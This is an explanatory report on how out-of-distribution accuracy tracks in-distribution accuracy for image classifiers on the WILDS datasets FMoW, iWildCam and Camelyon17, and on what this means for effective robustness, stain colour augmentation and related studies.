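# Accuracy on the line and effective robustness of pretrained models on the WILDS datasets

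## What do WILDS, accuracy on the line and effective robustness mean?

An image classifier assigns labels to pictures. Its developers usually measure its accuracy on pictures that they held back from training. This is called *in-distribution* (ID) accuracy because those pictures come from the same source as the training set. People then use the classifier on pictures from other sources, such as another hospital's microscope, a wildlife camera in a different forest, or a satellite pass from a later year. Researchers call the difference between the training data and the data in use a *distribution shift*. To measure its effect, they also compute the *out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy, which is the accuracy on labelled data from the new source. OOD accuracy is usually lower than ID accuracy, often by a lot.

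The drop in accuracy from in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) data is surprisingly regular. When researchers train many different models on one dataset and plot each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, the points often lie close to a single line. The pattern takes its name from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by Miller, Taori and colleagues. A model's *effective robustness* is its height above the line, which is how much better it does on OOD data than its ID accuracy would predict. Most of the early evidence for such lines came from photographs of everyday objects. Researchers can use WILDS, a collection of datasets from practical uses of machine learning, to test whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

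### Three image datasets from WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) brought together ten datasets of images, text, code and molecules in *WILDS*. Each example is labeled with its origin, such as the hospital, the camera, or the year and region. They included a dataset only if its distribution shift was realistic for the application and substantially lowered a standard model's performance. They also describe realistic shifts that they left out because performance barely changed. Most of the evidence on accuracy lines comes from three of the image datasets.

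FMoW (Functional Map of the World) consists of satellite images, and the model has to classify how the land or building in each image is used, choosing from 62 categories. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. The main score is *worst-region accuracy*, the accuracy in whichever of five world regions the model does worst. Between images from the training years and the OOD test images, the default model of Koh and colleagues drops from 59.7% to 53.0% in average accuracy, but from 58.3% to 32.3% in worst-region accuracy. The worst region on the later images is Africa, where the same model reached 69.1% on images from the training years. Neither the region nor the passage of time alone explains the drop. Koh and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is a different mix of labels in Africa, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more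 single homes.

iWildCam holds photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when they sense heat or motion. There are 182 classes. One of them is "empty", and it covers about a third of all the images. Models train on photos from 243 cameras and take the OOD test on photos from 48 others. The ID test uses the training cameras on different days. Here the score is *macro F1*. For each species one computes the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's "ocelot" answers are right) and recall (how many of the ocelots it finds), and then averages over the classes. A rare animal thus counts as much as an empty frame. Plain accuracy would make the shift look mild, since the default model only slips from 75.7% to 71.6%, whereas its macro F1 falls by 16 points. Macro F1 is not strictly an accuracy, but like accuracy it runs from 0 to 1, and Miller and colleagues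 plot it in the same way.

For the third dataset, Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues cut microscope slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients into small patches. The model predicts whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Half the patches do, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The more than 300,000 training patches come from only 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The OOD test patches come from ten slides of a new hospital, which Koh and colleagues picked because its patches looked the most distinctive. Hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. Camelyon17 has no ID test set, only ID validation patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so its "in-distribution" scores don't measure accuracy on new slides.

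The table gives the scores of the default models that Koh and colleagues trained, in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated training runs in brackets.

| | FMoW | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 76,863 | 129,809 | 302,436 |
| OOD test images | 22,108 | 42,791 | 85,054 |
| Score | worst-region accuracy | macro F1 | accuracy |
| ID score | 58.3 (0.9) | 47.0 (1.4) | 93.2 (5.2) |
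| OOD score | 32.3 (1.3) | 31.0 (1.3) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Default network | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
| Starting weights | ImageNet | ImageNet | random |

A low OOD score may reflect harder images rather than the shift itself. Koh and colleagues checked this on two of the datasets by adding some data from the new source to training. On FMoW, worst-region accuracy on the later images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. On Camelyon17, adding a single slide from the test hospital raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. Much of the loss in both cases therefore comes from the shift. They did not run this check on iWildCam, arguing that cameras assigned at random to training and test should be about equally difficult.

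### Where the line came from

The finding grew out of a suspicion that test sets had been overused. For about ten years, researchers had tuned their models on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes). The steady progress might partly reflect models fitted to the quirks of those particular test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. They matched even the keywords. For example, a table of horse pictures in the earlier *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) lists the keyword "arabian" at 1.14% of the new set and 1.12% of the old one.

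Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula gave the new accuracy from the old:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slopes were greater than 1, meaning that each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with more than one extra point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that tuning had inflated the old scores. If it had, the most recent models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained less and less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models were sensitive to the difference.

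A line this tight can serve as a baseline for judging robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used it that way, evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. A training technique that improves a model everywhere will raise its accuracy on a shifted test set without making it any less sensitive to the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore objected to much earlier work that had called a technique "robust" because it raised accuracy on some shifted test set. They give the example of one model with 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another with 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the tests, compared with 5 for the first. Separating general improvement from reduced sensitivity to the shift requires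 knowing what shifted accuracy is normal for a model with a given standard accuracy, which can be read from the line.

### From many models to one number

Miller and colleagues extended this analysis beyond ImageNet and related datasets to others, including FMoW, iWildCam and Camelyon17, using more than 3,000 trained models. The procedure, whose last step comes from Taori and colleagues, is as follows.

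1. Train many models on the task's own training set. Vary the architecture, the random seed, the optimiser, the length of training and the amount of data.
2. Score each model on the ID test set and on the OOD test set. Each model is now one point in a scatter plot.
3. Rescale both scores with the probit function (explained below).
4. Fit a straight line to the baseline models.
5. For any model of interest, look up the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy, convert it back to percent, and subtract it from the model's actual OOD accuracy.

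The result is interesting because the models in the first step are varied. If they were all close copies of one network, finding them on a line would be unsurprising. Miller and colleagues therefore included old methods, such as nearest neighbours and random forests, alongside modern neural networks.

Accuracy is rescaled because it stops at 0% and 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages must be wrong somewhere. The CIFAR-10 formula above predicts 0% on the new images for a model with 43% on the old ones, although blind guessing among ten classes gets 10%. The probit scale has no such limits. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes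 roughly 3. The scale stretches near the top, where small gains in percent are hard to achieve. Miller and colleagues report that the trends are substantially straighter after this rescaling. Taori and colleagues used the logit instead, the logarithm of a/(1 − a) for an accuracy a, which has a very similar shape.

With slope *m* and intercept *b*, the line on the probit scale is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = *m* · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*

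and in ordinary accuracies the prediction for a model with ID accuracy *x* is

β(*x*) = Φ(*m* · Φ⁻¹(*x*) + *b*).

The effective robustness ρ of a model *f* is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

ρ(*f*) = OOD accuracy of *f* − β(ID accuracy of *f*).

A model whose effective robustness ρ is zero sits on the line. Its accuracy usually still drops under the shift, because the line normally runs well below the diagonal on which the two accuracies would be equal. The usual measure of how closely the points follow the line is R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. R² differs a great deal among the three WILDS datasets. Where it is low, the line gives no reliable prediction to subtract from a model's OOD accuracy, so ρ means little.

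Harder OOD images affect ρ less than they affect the raw drop, because ρ compares models on the same pair of test sets. A harder OOD test set lowers the whole line but doesn't necessarily change a model's height above it.

### Which models count as the baseline

A model's ρ depends on which models are used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues used 78 models, all trained on the standard ImageNet training set without any technique aimed at robustness. The equivalent on WILDS is a set of models trained only on the task's own images.

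The default models for FMoW and iWildCam start from networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, not from random weights (see the last row of the table). Koh and colleagues then *fine-tuned* these networks, meaning that they continued training all the weights on the WILDS images. A model trained this way is called a *pretrained model*. Suppose ImageNet pretraining did make models more robust on iWildCam, and a researcher drew the baseline through these defaults. The line would already include the benefit, so a pretrained model measured against it would have an effective robustness near zero. Measuring the effect of pretraining therefore requires a line through models trained from scratch, which Miller and colleagues trained for this purpose.

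Camelyon17's default network, by contrast, starts from random weights. Koh and colleagues also ask for training from scratch in their leaderboard track for general-purpose methods on this dataset. The Camelyon17 defaults can therefore serve as baseline models without changes.

Pretraining also makes "in-distribution" (ID) ambiguous, because a network trained on ImageNet and then on satellite images has two training distributions. Miller and colleagues use ID for the task's own training source, whatever the model was trained on before, and this report does the same. The label fits slightly less well for *zero-shot* models, which are pretrained but get no training on the task, so neither test set is closer to their training data than the other. The best-known models above the ImageNet lines are zero-shot CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions.

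### A worked example

Suppose the baseline line for a two-class task has slope 0.7 and intercept 0 on the probit scale. (Miller and colleagues used the same slope in a simulation with artificial data.) The probit of 0.95 is 1.645, and 0.7 times that is 1.151. Converting back, Φ(1.151) is 0.875. So an ordinary model with an ID accuracy of 95% should get 87.5% on the new data.

If the model gets 90% OOD, its effective robustness is +2.5 points. It still loses 5 points to the shift, but an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would lose 7.5.

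Whether a 2.5-point advantage is meaningful depends on the noise. With 10,000 test images, Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy at no more than one point either way. Randomness in training adds more noise. When the default models for FMoW and iWildCam were retrained with different random seeds, their OOD scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a 2.5-point advantage in a single model would be only suggestive. On Camelyon17 the standard deviation was 6.4 points, so the same advantage in a single model would be no evidence of a real difference.

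### How a worse model can score higher

We can deliberately worsen a model that starts exactly on the line, at 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy, by replacing its answers on a random half of the images with coin flips. A coin flip is right half the time, so ID accuracy falls to the average of 95% and 50%, which is 72.5%. OOD accuracy falls to the average of 87.5% and 50%, which is 68.75%.

The line predicts 66.2% accuracy on new data for a model with 72.5% on familiar data, since the probit of 0.725 is 0.598, times 0.7 is 0.418, and Φ(0.418) is 0.662. The spoiled model scores about 2.5 points above this prediction. It therefore has the same effective robustness as the good model in the previous example, although it has lost 22.5 points on familiar data and almost 19 on new data.

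| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, on the line | 95% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |
| Better model | 95% | 90% | 87.5% | +2.5 |
| Ordinary model, half coin flips | 72.5% | 68.75% | 66.2% | +2.5 |

The gain comes from the shape of the line. Plotted in ordinary percentages, the probit line with slope 0.7 is a curve that starts at 50% on both tests, the accuracy of coin flipping, and rises slowly at first and then steeply towards 100%. Replacing some of a model's answers with coin flips moves it back towards that starting point along a straight chord, which lies above the curve. The gain in effective robustness is largest, about 2.8 points, when coin flips replace roughly a third of the answers. Measuring the height in probit units would not remove the gain, because the spoiled model would still be above the line, though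 only about half as far as the better model.

A technique can place a model above the line and still lower its OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore defined a second quantity, *relative robustness*, which is the OOD accuracy of a model with a technique applied minus the OOD accuracy of the same model without it. They tested models with adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input, on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a set of video clips in which the shifted score counts the model's worst answer among neighbouring frames. The adversarially trained models were 6.7 points above the line on average. Those based on ResNet-50, which could be compared with the same network without adversarial training, averaged 4.3 points above the line, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning that they were less accurate on those clips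 than the plain network.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) also warn, in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, that a model can be well above the line and still have low OOD accuracy compared with other models. Effective robustness is useful for detecting that a model responds unusually to a shift, but we also need its OOD accuracy to tell whether it is any better on the new data.

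## On which WILDS datasets do the two accuracies follow a line?

Of the ten WILDS datasets, only FMoW has a line nearly as tight as the ones on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On iWildCam the points scatter much more, especially for models trained from scratch, and Camelyon17 has no line that could serve as a baseline. The evidence for the other seven is limited. RxRx1 (cell images) probably has a line. On CivilComments (online comments), the trend seems to flatten at high ID accuracy.

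### How tight the lines are

Miller and colleagues trained 592 models on FMoW, 197 on iWildCam and 461 on Camelyon17. Most of the rest of their about 3,000 models were for CIFAR-10. They fitted the lines to only some of these models. On FMoW, for example, they left out every model with an ID accuracy below 10%, because scores that low are noisy.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted the lines again while studying how often pairs of models give the same answer. For FMoW, iWildCam and Camelyon17 they used the neural networks that Miller and colleagues had trained, so their results check the fitting but do not independently replicate the earlier findings.

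The table gives both sets of fits, along with two from outside WILDS for comparison. ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Because R² values near 1 are hard to compare, the last column converts them to √(1 − R²), the typical distance of the points from the line as a share of the spread in OOD scores. It would be 0% if every model were on the line and 100% if the ID score were useless for predicting the OOD score.

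| Dataset | Models in the fit | Source | R² | Scatter left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | Miller and colleagues | 0.997 | 5% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 219 | Miller and colleagues | 0.996 | 6% |
| FMoW | 162 | Miller and colleagues | 0.984 | 13% |
| FMoW | 161 | Baek and colleagues | 0.998 | 4% |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | Miller and colleagues | 0.881 | 34% |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 63 | Miller and colleagues | 0.536 | 68% |
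| iWildCam, both kinds together | 157 | Baek and colleagues | 0.738 | 51% |
| Camelyon17, both kinds together | 269 | Baek and colleagues | 0.263 | 86% |

For iWildCam models trained from scratch, knowing the ID score reduces the spread in OOD scores by only about a third. The two sources are not strictly comparable on this dataset. Baek and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of correct answers, whereas Miller and colleagues used macro F1. Baek and colleagues also report that pretrained and from-scratch models follow the same line, while Miller and colleagues found a separate trend for each group.

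R² also depends on how varied the models are. If a plot includes some very weak models and some very strong ones, R² rises even when the points are no closer to the line. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD accuracy, includes a case in which a few outliers produce a high R² without a strong linear relation. That case concerns prediction scores and not ID accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same. The FMoW fit runs from simple classifiers on raw pixels up to pretrained networks, so it's worth checking the line in percentage points as well. The FMoW line of Baek and colleagues is

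Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.952 · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.163.

The default FMoW model of Koh and colleagues has an average ID accuracy of 59.7%. This formula gives it a predicted OOD accuracy of 52.8%, and its actual average was 53.0%. This checks the line against only one model, but that model was not among those used to determine the line.

### Why the iWildCam points scatter

Much of the scatter on iWildCam could be measurement error. Many of the species have ten or fewer photos in the test data, so a few chance hits or misses on a rare species can change the overall macro F1 score.

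Miller and colleagues trained ten architectures on iWildCam with a range of learning rates and amounts of weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero to limit overfitting, and estimated an error bar for each model. Without weight decay, every error bar crossed the line except those of AlexNet (an old network) trained from scratch, which fell slightly below it. The results are therefore consistent with a linear relationship plus noise, but they don't establish one, because error bars this wide would also hide real departures from the line.

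Wrong labels explain little of the scatter on iWildCam. Its labels come from whole bursts of images, so some frames are labeled with an animal that had already left. When Miller and colleagues used an automatic animal detector to drop doubtful frames from the evaluation, R² rose by only 0.01 or 0.02. How the photos are split between training and ID test has a much larger effect, which a later section describes.

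### What moves a model along the FMoW line

To check whether the tight line through 162 models was an accident of how those models were trained, Miller and colleagues tested three very different kinds of model on FMoW: random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the raw pixels; linear classifiers built on random image features; and ResNets, a standard family of deep networks. They varied the settings, training length and amount of data, and compared the results with the line they had already fitted. For average accuracy, R² stayed above 0.99 in every check.

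Random forests fall on the same line as deep networks, so the line is not specific to deep networks. Forests have no built-in representation of shape or texture, and if deep networks lost accuracy in later years because of the particular features they learn, the forests should have been off the line. Forests on raw pixels are weak classifiers, so alone they test only the lower end of the line. But the same checks include ResNets with very little training, which can be just as inaccurate, so the two kinds of model can be compared there.

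Changing the settings did not consistently move models off the line on FMoW either. The forests had between 10 and 200 trees, and the ResNets had between 18 and 101 layers, with weight decay from 0.00001 to 100,000. A well-chosen weight decay might have put a network above the line by keeping it from relying on details specific to the training years.

To test the effect of training length, Miller and colleagues trained the ResNets for 70 epochs (passes through the training data) and scored them after each one. The points did not sink below the line as training went on, as they would have if the networks had first learned general patterns and later memorised quirks of the training years. Stopping early therefore makes an FMoW model less accurate without making it more robust. However, snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so 70 of them are much weaker evidence than 70 separately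 trained models.

The amount of training data ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 images, drawn at random from the full training set. Models trained on few images had the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from their low ID accuracy. They were not unusually sensitive to the shift, even though they might have seen only a handful of airports, for instance. Adding images of the same kind moved models up the line. Collecting more images from the same years therefore improves accuracy on later images, but only as much as any other change that raises ID accuracy by the same amount.

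OOD accuracy can be measured as a worldwide average or as accuracy in the worst region. The average could follow a line even if models with equal ID accuracy had very different worst-region accuracies. Miller and colleagues plotted both measures, for images from 2013 to 2016 and for images from 2016 to 2018, and R² was at least 0.98 in all four plots. When they varied the settings, training length and data, R² was somewhat lower for worst-region accuracy but still above 0.91. Some drop is expected, because a single region has fewer images than the whole test set and the worst region isn't always the same one.

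All of these changes can raise or lower a model's accuracy, but they leave its effective robustness near zero. By the formula above, a model with 40% ID accuracy should get 34.3% on the later images, and one with 60% should get 53.1%. The second model should score almost 19 points higher there, but the gap between its two accuracies is slightly larger, at 6.9 points instead of 5.7. Improving ID accuracy can therefore raise OOD accuracy on FMoW, but closing the gap would take a change that these checks did not include.

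The choice of optimiser, the rule by which training adjusts a network's weights, might move a model off the FMoW line. Miller and colleagues used the optimiser Adam by default on FMoW and did not try another in their checks. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compared optimisers by training over 20,000 models on ten other datasets. Within the group of models with the highest ID accuracy, those trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, an older and simpler method, had higher OOD accuracy than those trained with Adam on 11 of 12 tasks. FMoW was not among the datasets, so the question remains open there.

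### What a loose line does to effective robustness

Effective robustness is measured relative to the line, so any uncertainty in the line carries over to it. Suppose the OOD scores of the from-scratch iWildCam models have a standard deviation of 5 points. With an R² of 0.536, their typical distance from the line is then 3.4 points. If these distances follow a normal distribution, about one in five of these ordinary models is at least 3 points above the line. With the same standard deviation and FMoW's R² of 0.984, the typical distance is only 0.6 points, and a model 3 points above the line would be exceptional.

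Averaging over many pretrained models removes much of this scatter but cannot correct an error in the line itself. If the 63 from-scratch models were independent, the standard error of the slope would be about 12% of the slope, compared with 1% on FMoW. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the 63 are the same architecture with different settings.

An error in the slope matters most at the ends of the line, where pretrained models tend to be. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining raised both ID and OOD scores, so pretrained models have to be compared with a part of the line where there are few from-scratch models. In the example with a 5-point spread, the standard error of the predicted OOD score is 0.4 points at the from-scratch models' average ID score, and 1 point for a model whose ID score is two standard deviations above that average.

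Noise in the ID scores also makes a fitted line too flat, so the line predicts too low an OOD score for models with high ID scores, and these models look more robust than they are. This is a real concern on iWildCam, where the ID test set has only 8,154 images for 182 classes. A difference of a point or two from the from-scratch line on iWildCam is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when averaged over many models.

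### RxRx1, CivilComments and Amazon

RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells, and the task is to identify which genetic treatment the cells received. The OOD images come from new batches of the experiment. Baek and colleagues trained 36 models on this dataset (30 ResNets and six DenseNets), 16 of them pretrained on ImageNet. They count RxRx1 among the datasets with a strong linear correlation. They also estimated its line without OOD labels, using a method explained in a later section. The models' OOD accuracies differed from that line by 0.5 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for FMoW.

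The evidence for RxRx1 is still weaker than for FMoW. There are fewer models, from only two families of networks, and half a point is strong evidence only if the models' accuracies are far apart. However, Baek and colleagues varied the optimiser on RxRx1, using Adam, a variant of Adam and stochastic gradient descent, and the points stayed close to the line.

For CivilComments the trend seems to be a curve. The task is to classify comments on online articles as toxic or not, and the dataset is meant to expose poor performance on comments that mention particular demographic groups. Naganuma and colleagues plotted ID against OOD accuracy on the probit scale and found what they call a diminishing return, where OOD accuracy levels off while ID accuracy continues to rise. A straight line fitted to such data would overestimate the OOD accuracy of the best models, so they would seem to have negative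 effective robustness only because the trend is curved.

On this dataset, models with similar ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy depending on the optimiser. The best OOD accuracy was 60.1% with Nesterov momentum, a variant of gradient descent, and 46.8% with Adam.

All of these models, however, are versions of DistilBERT trained with different settings. DistilBERT is a language model already pretrained on a large amount of text, so there are no from-scratch models to serve as a baseline. The plot shows that tuning DistilBERT for ID accuracy yields diminishing gains in OOD accuracy, but not whether a wide range of text classifiers would follow the same curve.

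Naganuma and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on Amazon, where the task is to predict the star rating of a product review and the OOD test uses reviewers who are not in the training data. When they discuss the different trends, they do not say which one Amazon follows. The usual score on this dataset, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, would make a line hard to see. The best results with the five optimisers are all 52.0%, 53.3% or 54.7%, probably because the score is one person's accuracy on a small number of reviews. Baek and colleagues also plot 99 models on Amazon reviews, but for a reading-comprehension test outside WILDS.

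### The datasets without a test

The remaining four datasets are PovertyMap (estimating a village's wealth from satellite images), GlobalWheat (finding wheat heads in photographs of fields), OGB-MolPCBA (predicting the biological activity of molecules) and Py150 (completing computer code). Miller et al., Baek et al. and Naganuma et al. include none of them, but other researchers may have published suitable plots.

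Some of these datasets would also need a different kind of plot. The score on PovertyMap is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, which can be negative, and the probit of a negative number is undefined. The score on FMoW is the share of correct labels, so a straight line there is weak evidence of what such a plot would look like.

### Work since 2025

Training new models on FMoW and iWildCam would be the best test of the 2021 results. Our search found no such replication from 2025 or 2026, but a fuller search might.

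Two recent papers instead dispute what the lines mean. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that lines appear because popular benchmarks lack the most harmful shifts, in which a misleading shortcut stops working. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that a line over a whole OOD test set can hide groups of examples for which it does not hold. They report using an algorithm to find such groups in widely used benchmarks.

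The worst-region results on FMoW partly answer the second argument, because the line also holds in that important part of the test set. But Miller and colleagues grouped the images by geographic region, whereas an algorithm can search for whichever images break the pattern. Even a tight line in every region would not rule out failures on a smaller group, such as one type of building.

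## Why is there no stable line on the Camelyon17 tissue images?

On Camelyon17, a model's ID accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues trained neural networks and random-feature classifiers on it from scratch, with a range of random seeds. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. The R² is 0.40. (The 0.263 in the earlier table comes from a fit that also includes models pretrained on ImageNet.)

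Colour is the best-supported cause. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and networks that do equally well on the training hospitals can depend on colour to very different degrees. The small number of slides in the test set probably adds to the scatter, but the evidence for that comes from a simulation on other images.

### Random seeds

Random variation between training runs seems to explain little of the scatter. Koh and colleagues did find a standard deviation of 6.4 points between seeds for the default network. But when Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by training each model ten times and plotting the averages, R² was 0.39, almost the same as for single runs.

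If random variation between runs explained all the scatter around the line, averaging ten independent runs would have raised R² from 0.40 to about 0.87. The line accounts for 40% of the variance in OOD accuracy, and averaging would divide the other 60% by ten, making R² 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06). But R² did not rise, so some architectures seem to do consistently better at the new hospital than others with the same ID accuracy.

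### Early stopping

Those models were trained to convergence, and their OOD accuracy might have drifted late in training. Miller and colleagues therefore also took the earlier checkpoint with the best validation accuracy from each run, and again averaged over ten seeds. R² rose to 0.77 when they chose checkpoints using ID validation patches, but was only 0.46 when they used patches from a fourth hospital, as Koh and colleagues recommend.

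The fourth hospital probably helps so little because high accuracy there doesn't imply high accuracy at the test hospital. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) compared the two accuracies epoch by epoch for several training algorithms and found essentially no correlation on Camelyon17. A single network can also be much more accurate at one new hospital than at another. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch reached 96.6% accuracy on the ID validation patches, but 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other.

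The rise to 0.77 is harder to explain, and Miller and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. Some of the scatter may arise late in training, when ID accuracy has stopped improving but the network is still changing. The measurement is also complicated by the lack of a separate ID test set in Camelyon17, so the same patches may have been used both to select checkpoints and to compute the ID scores.

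Even if the 0.77 is sound, it describes averages of ten runs, so a line fitted to them would not be a suitable baseline for judging a single model.

### ImageNet weights

Starting from ImageNet weights did not produce a line. R² was 0.05 for single runs and 0.14 for averages over ten seeds. Pretraining might have helped because it gives networks a much broader set of visual features. Networks trained from scratch learn all their features from 30 slides, which might make them erratic.

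The low R² could partly reflect a narrow range of ID accuracies rather than more erratic models. But Miller and colleagues report that OOD accuracy still varied extremely widely, so a lack of general visual features is at most a small part of the problem.

### Staining colour

Laboratories stain tissue with hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) attributes the differences between hospitals' images to reagent concentrations, protocols and scanners.

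One way to make a network less dependent on a particular shade is *colour augmentation*. During training, a program changes the colours of each patch at random and leaves the label as it was. Hong's version works on the dyes themselves, using a standard model of how they absorb light:

**I** = I₀ · exp(−**W** **h**)

Here **I** is the colour of a pixel, I₀ is the incoming light, **W** describes which colours each dye absorbs, and **h** gives the amount of each dye at that pixel. The program estimates **W** and **h** from the image, alters them, and computes a new image in which only the staining has changed and the cells keep their shapes.

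Miller and colleagues used a colour jitter meant to imitate the visual differences between hospitals. It raised average OOD accuracy considerably, and R² reached 0.77 for single runs and 0.95 for averages over ten seeds. The table shows the earlier calculation repeated for all three training methods.

| Training | R², single runs | R² expected after averaging if all scatter were seed noise | R² found after averaging |
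|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| From ImageNet weights | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| With colour jitter | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

With colour jitter, the remaining scatter looks almost entirely like seed noise. The consistent differences between architectures mostly disappear, which suggests they came from how much each architecture relied on colour.

All the models trained with jitter had fairly high ID accuracy, and Miller and colleagues could not tell whether weaker models would follow the same trend. A narrow range of ID accuracies usually lowers R², so it doesn't explain the high R² of 0.95. However, the line provides no baseline for models with lower ID accuracy or models trained without the jitter.

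Later experiments confirm that colour augmentation improves accuracy at the new hospital. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) reached 90.5% with stain colour jitter, against 75.3% for the best alternative they tested. ID accuracy was similar, so it alone would not have revealed the gain.

Hong compared ten methods on the same network, a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch with five seeds. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent for six of the methods. The figures after ± are presumably standard deviations over the seeds.

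| Change to training | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 ± 11.3 |
| Stain normalisation | 78.0 ± 14.7 |
| Weak random changes to the dyes | 80.4 ± 6.6 |
| Strong random changes to the dyes | 88.4 ± 7.3 |
| Worst-case changes to the dyes (Hong's method) | 93.9 ± 1.6 |
| Worst-case changes to hue, contrast and sharpness | 56.4 ± 7.1 |

At each training step, Hong's method searches for the change in staining that most worsens the network's predictions, within a range estimated from 1,000 training images. The range allows the amount of each dye to vary by almost 100%.

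*Stain normalisation* instead converts the training and test images to a common colour distribution to try to remove the differences. In Hong's comparison it raised the average but left the results as unstable as before. *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019) warns that existing normalisation methods are not always effective and can produce colours that deviate from the intended template. Even after normalisation, images from the new hospital may therefore have colours unlike those in the training images.

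With only five seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Only Hong's method therefore clearly reduced the spread compared with plain training, and that result comes from Hong's own short paper. The gains in average accuracy from random changes to the dyes are better supported, since Miller and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also found them.

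The kind of augmentation matters, though it's less clear how. In Hong's table, training with worst-case changes to hue, contrast and sharpness did no better than plain training. But Gao and colleagues found that RandAugment, a generic set of random image changes, performed strongly on Camelyon17.

These experiments also can't separate the effects of the dyes from those of the scanners. *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019) reports that three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals shared one scanner and the other two each had their own. An unfamiliar shade could come from either the dye or the scanner, and colour jitter covers both. The colour changes that worked best in that study were "extreme and unnatural", which, according to the paper, was necessary to make the network use anything other than colour.

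### Why equally accurate models rely on colour differently

Stain colour does not cause cancer, but Gao and colleagues point out that it happens to correlate with the label in the training set, so a network can use it. The hospitals' patients also differ. At two of the three training hospitals most patients had an earlier stage of breast cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had a later stage. Stage affects how tumours look under the microscope. A network can therefore use a hospital's stain colours as a clue to what its tumours look like, but this clue is misleading at a new hospital.

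More patches from the same hospitals would not solve this. Gao and colleagues analysed a linear model in which some features vary from one source to another. Some of these features are useful everywhere, while the rest only appear useful because the training set has few sources. If there are fewer sources than features that vary between them, the training data are not enough to determine which features to use, however many examples each source provides. In Camelyon17 the sources are hospitals, and only three are used for training.

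Colour augmentation makes the misleading features useless during training, so the model has fewer features to choose among. In the linear model, the upper bound on the extra OOD error shrinks roughly in proportion to log(*D*)/*D*, where *D* is the number of sources. The proof covers only linear regression with an ideal augmentation, so this is only a plausible explanation for deep networks.

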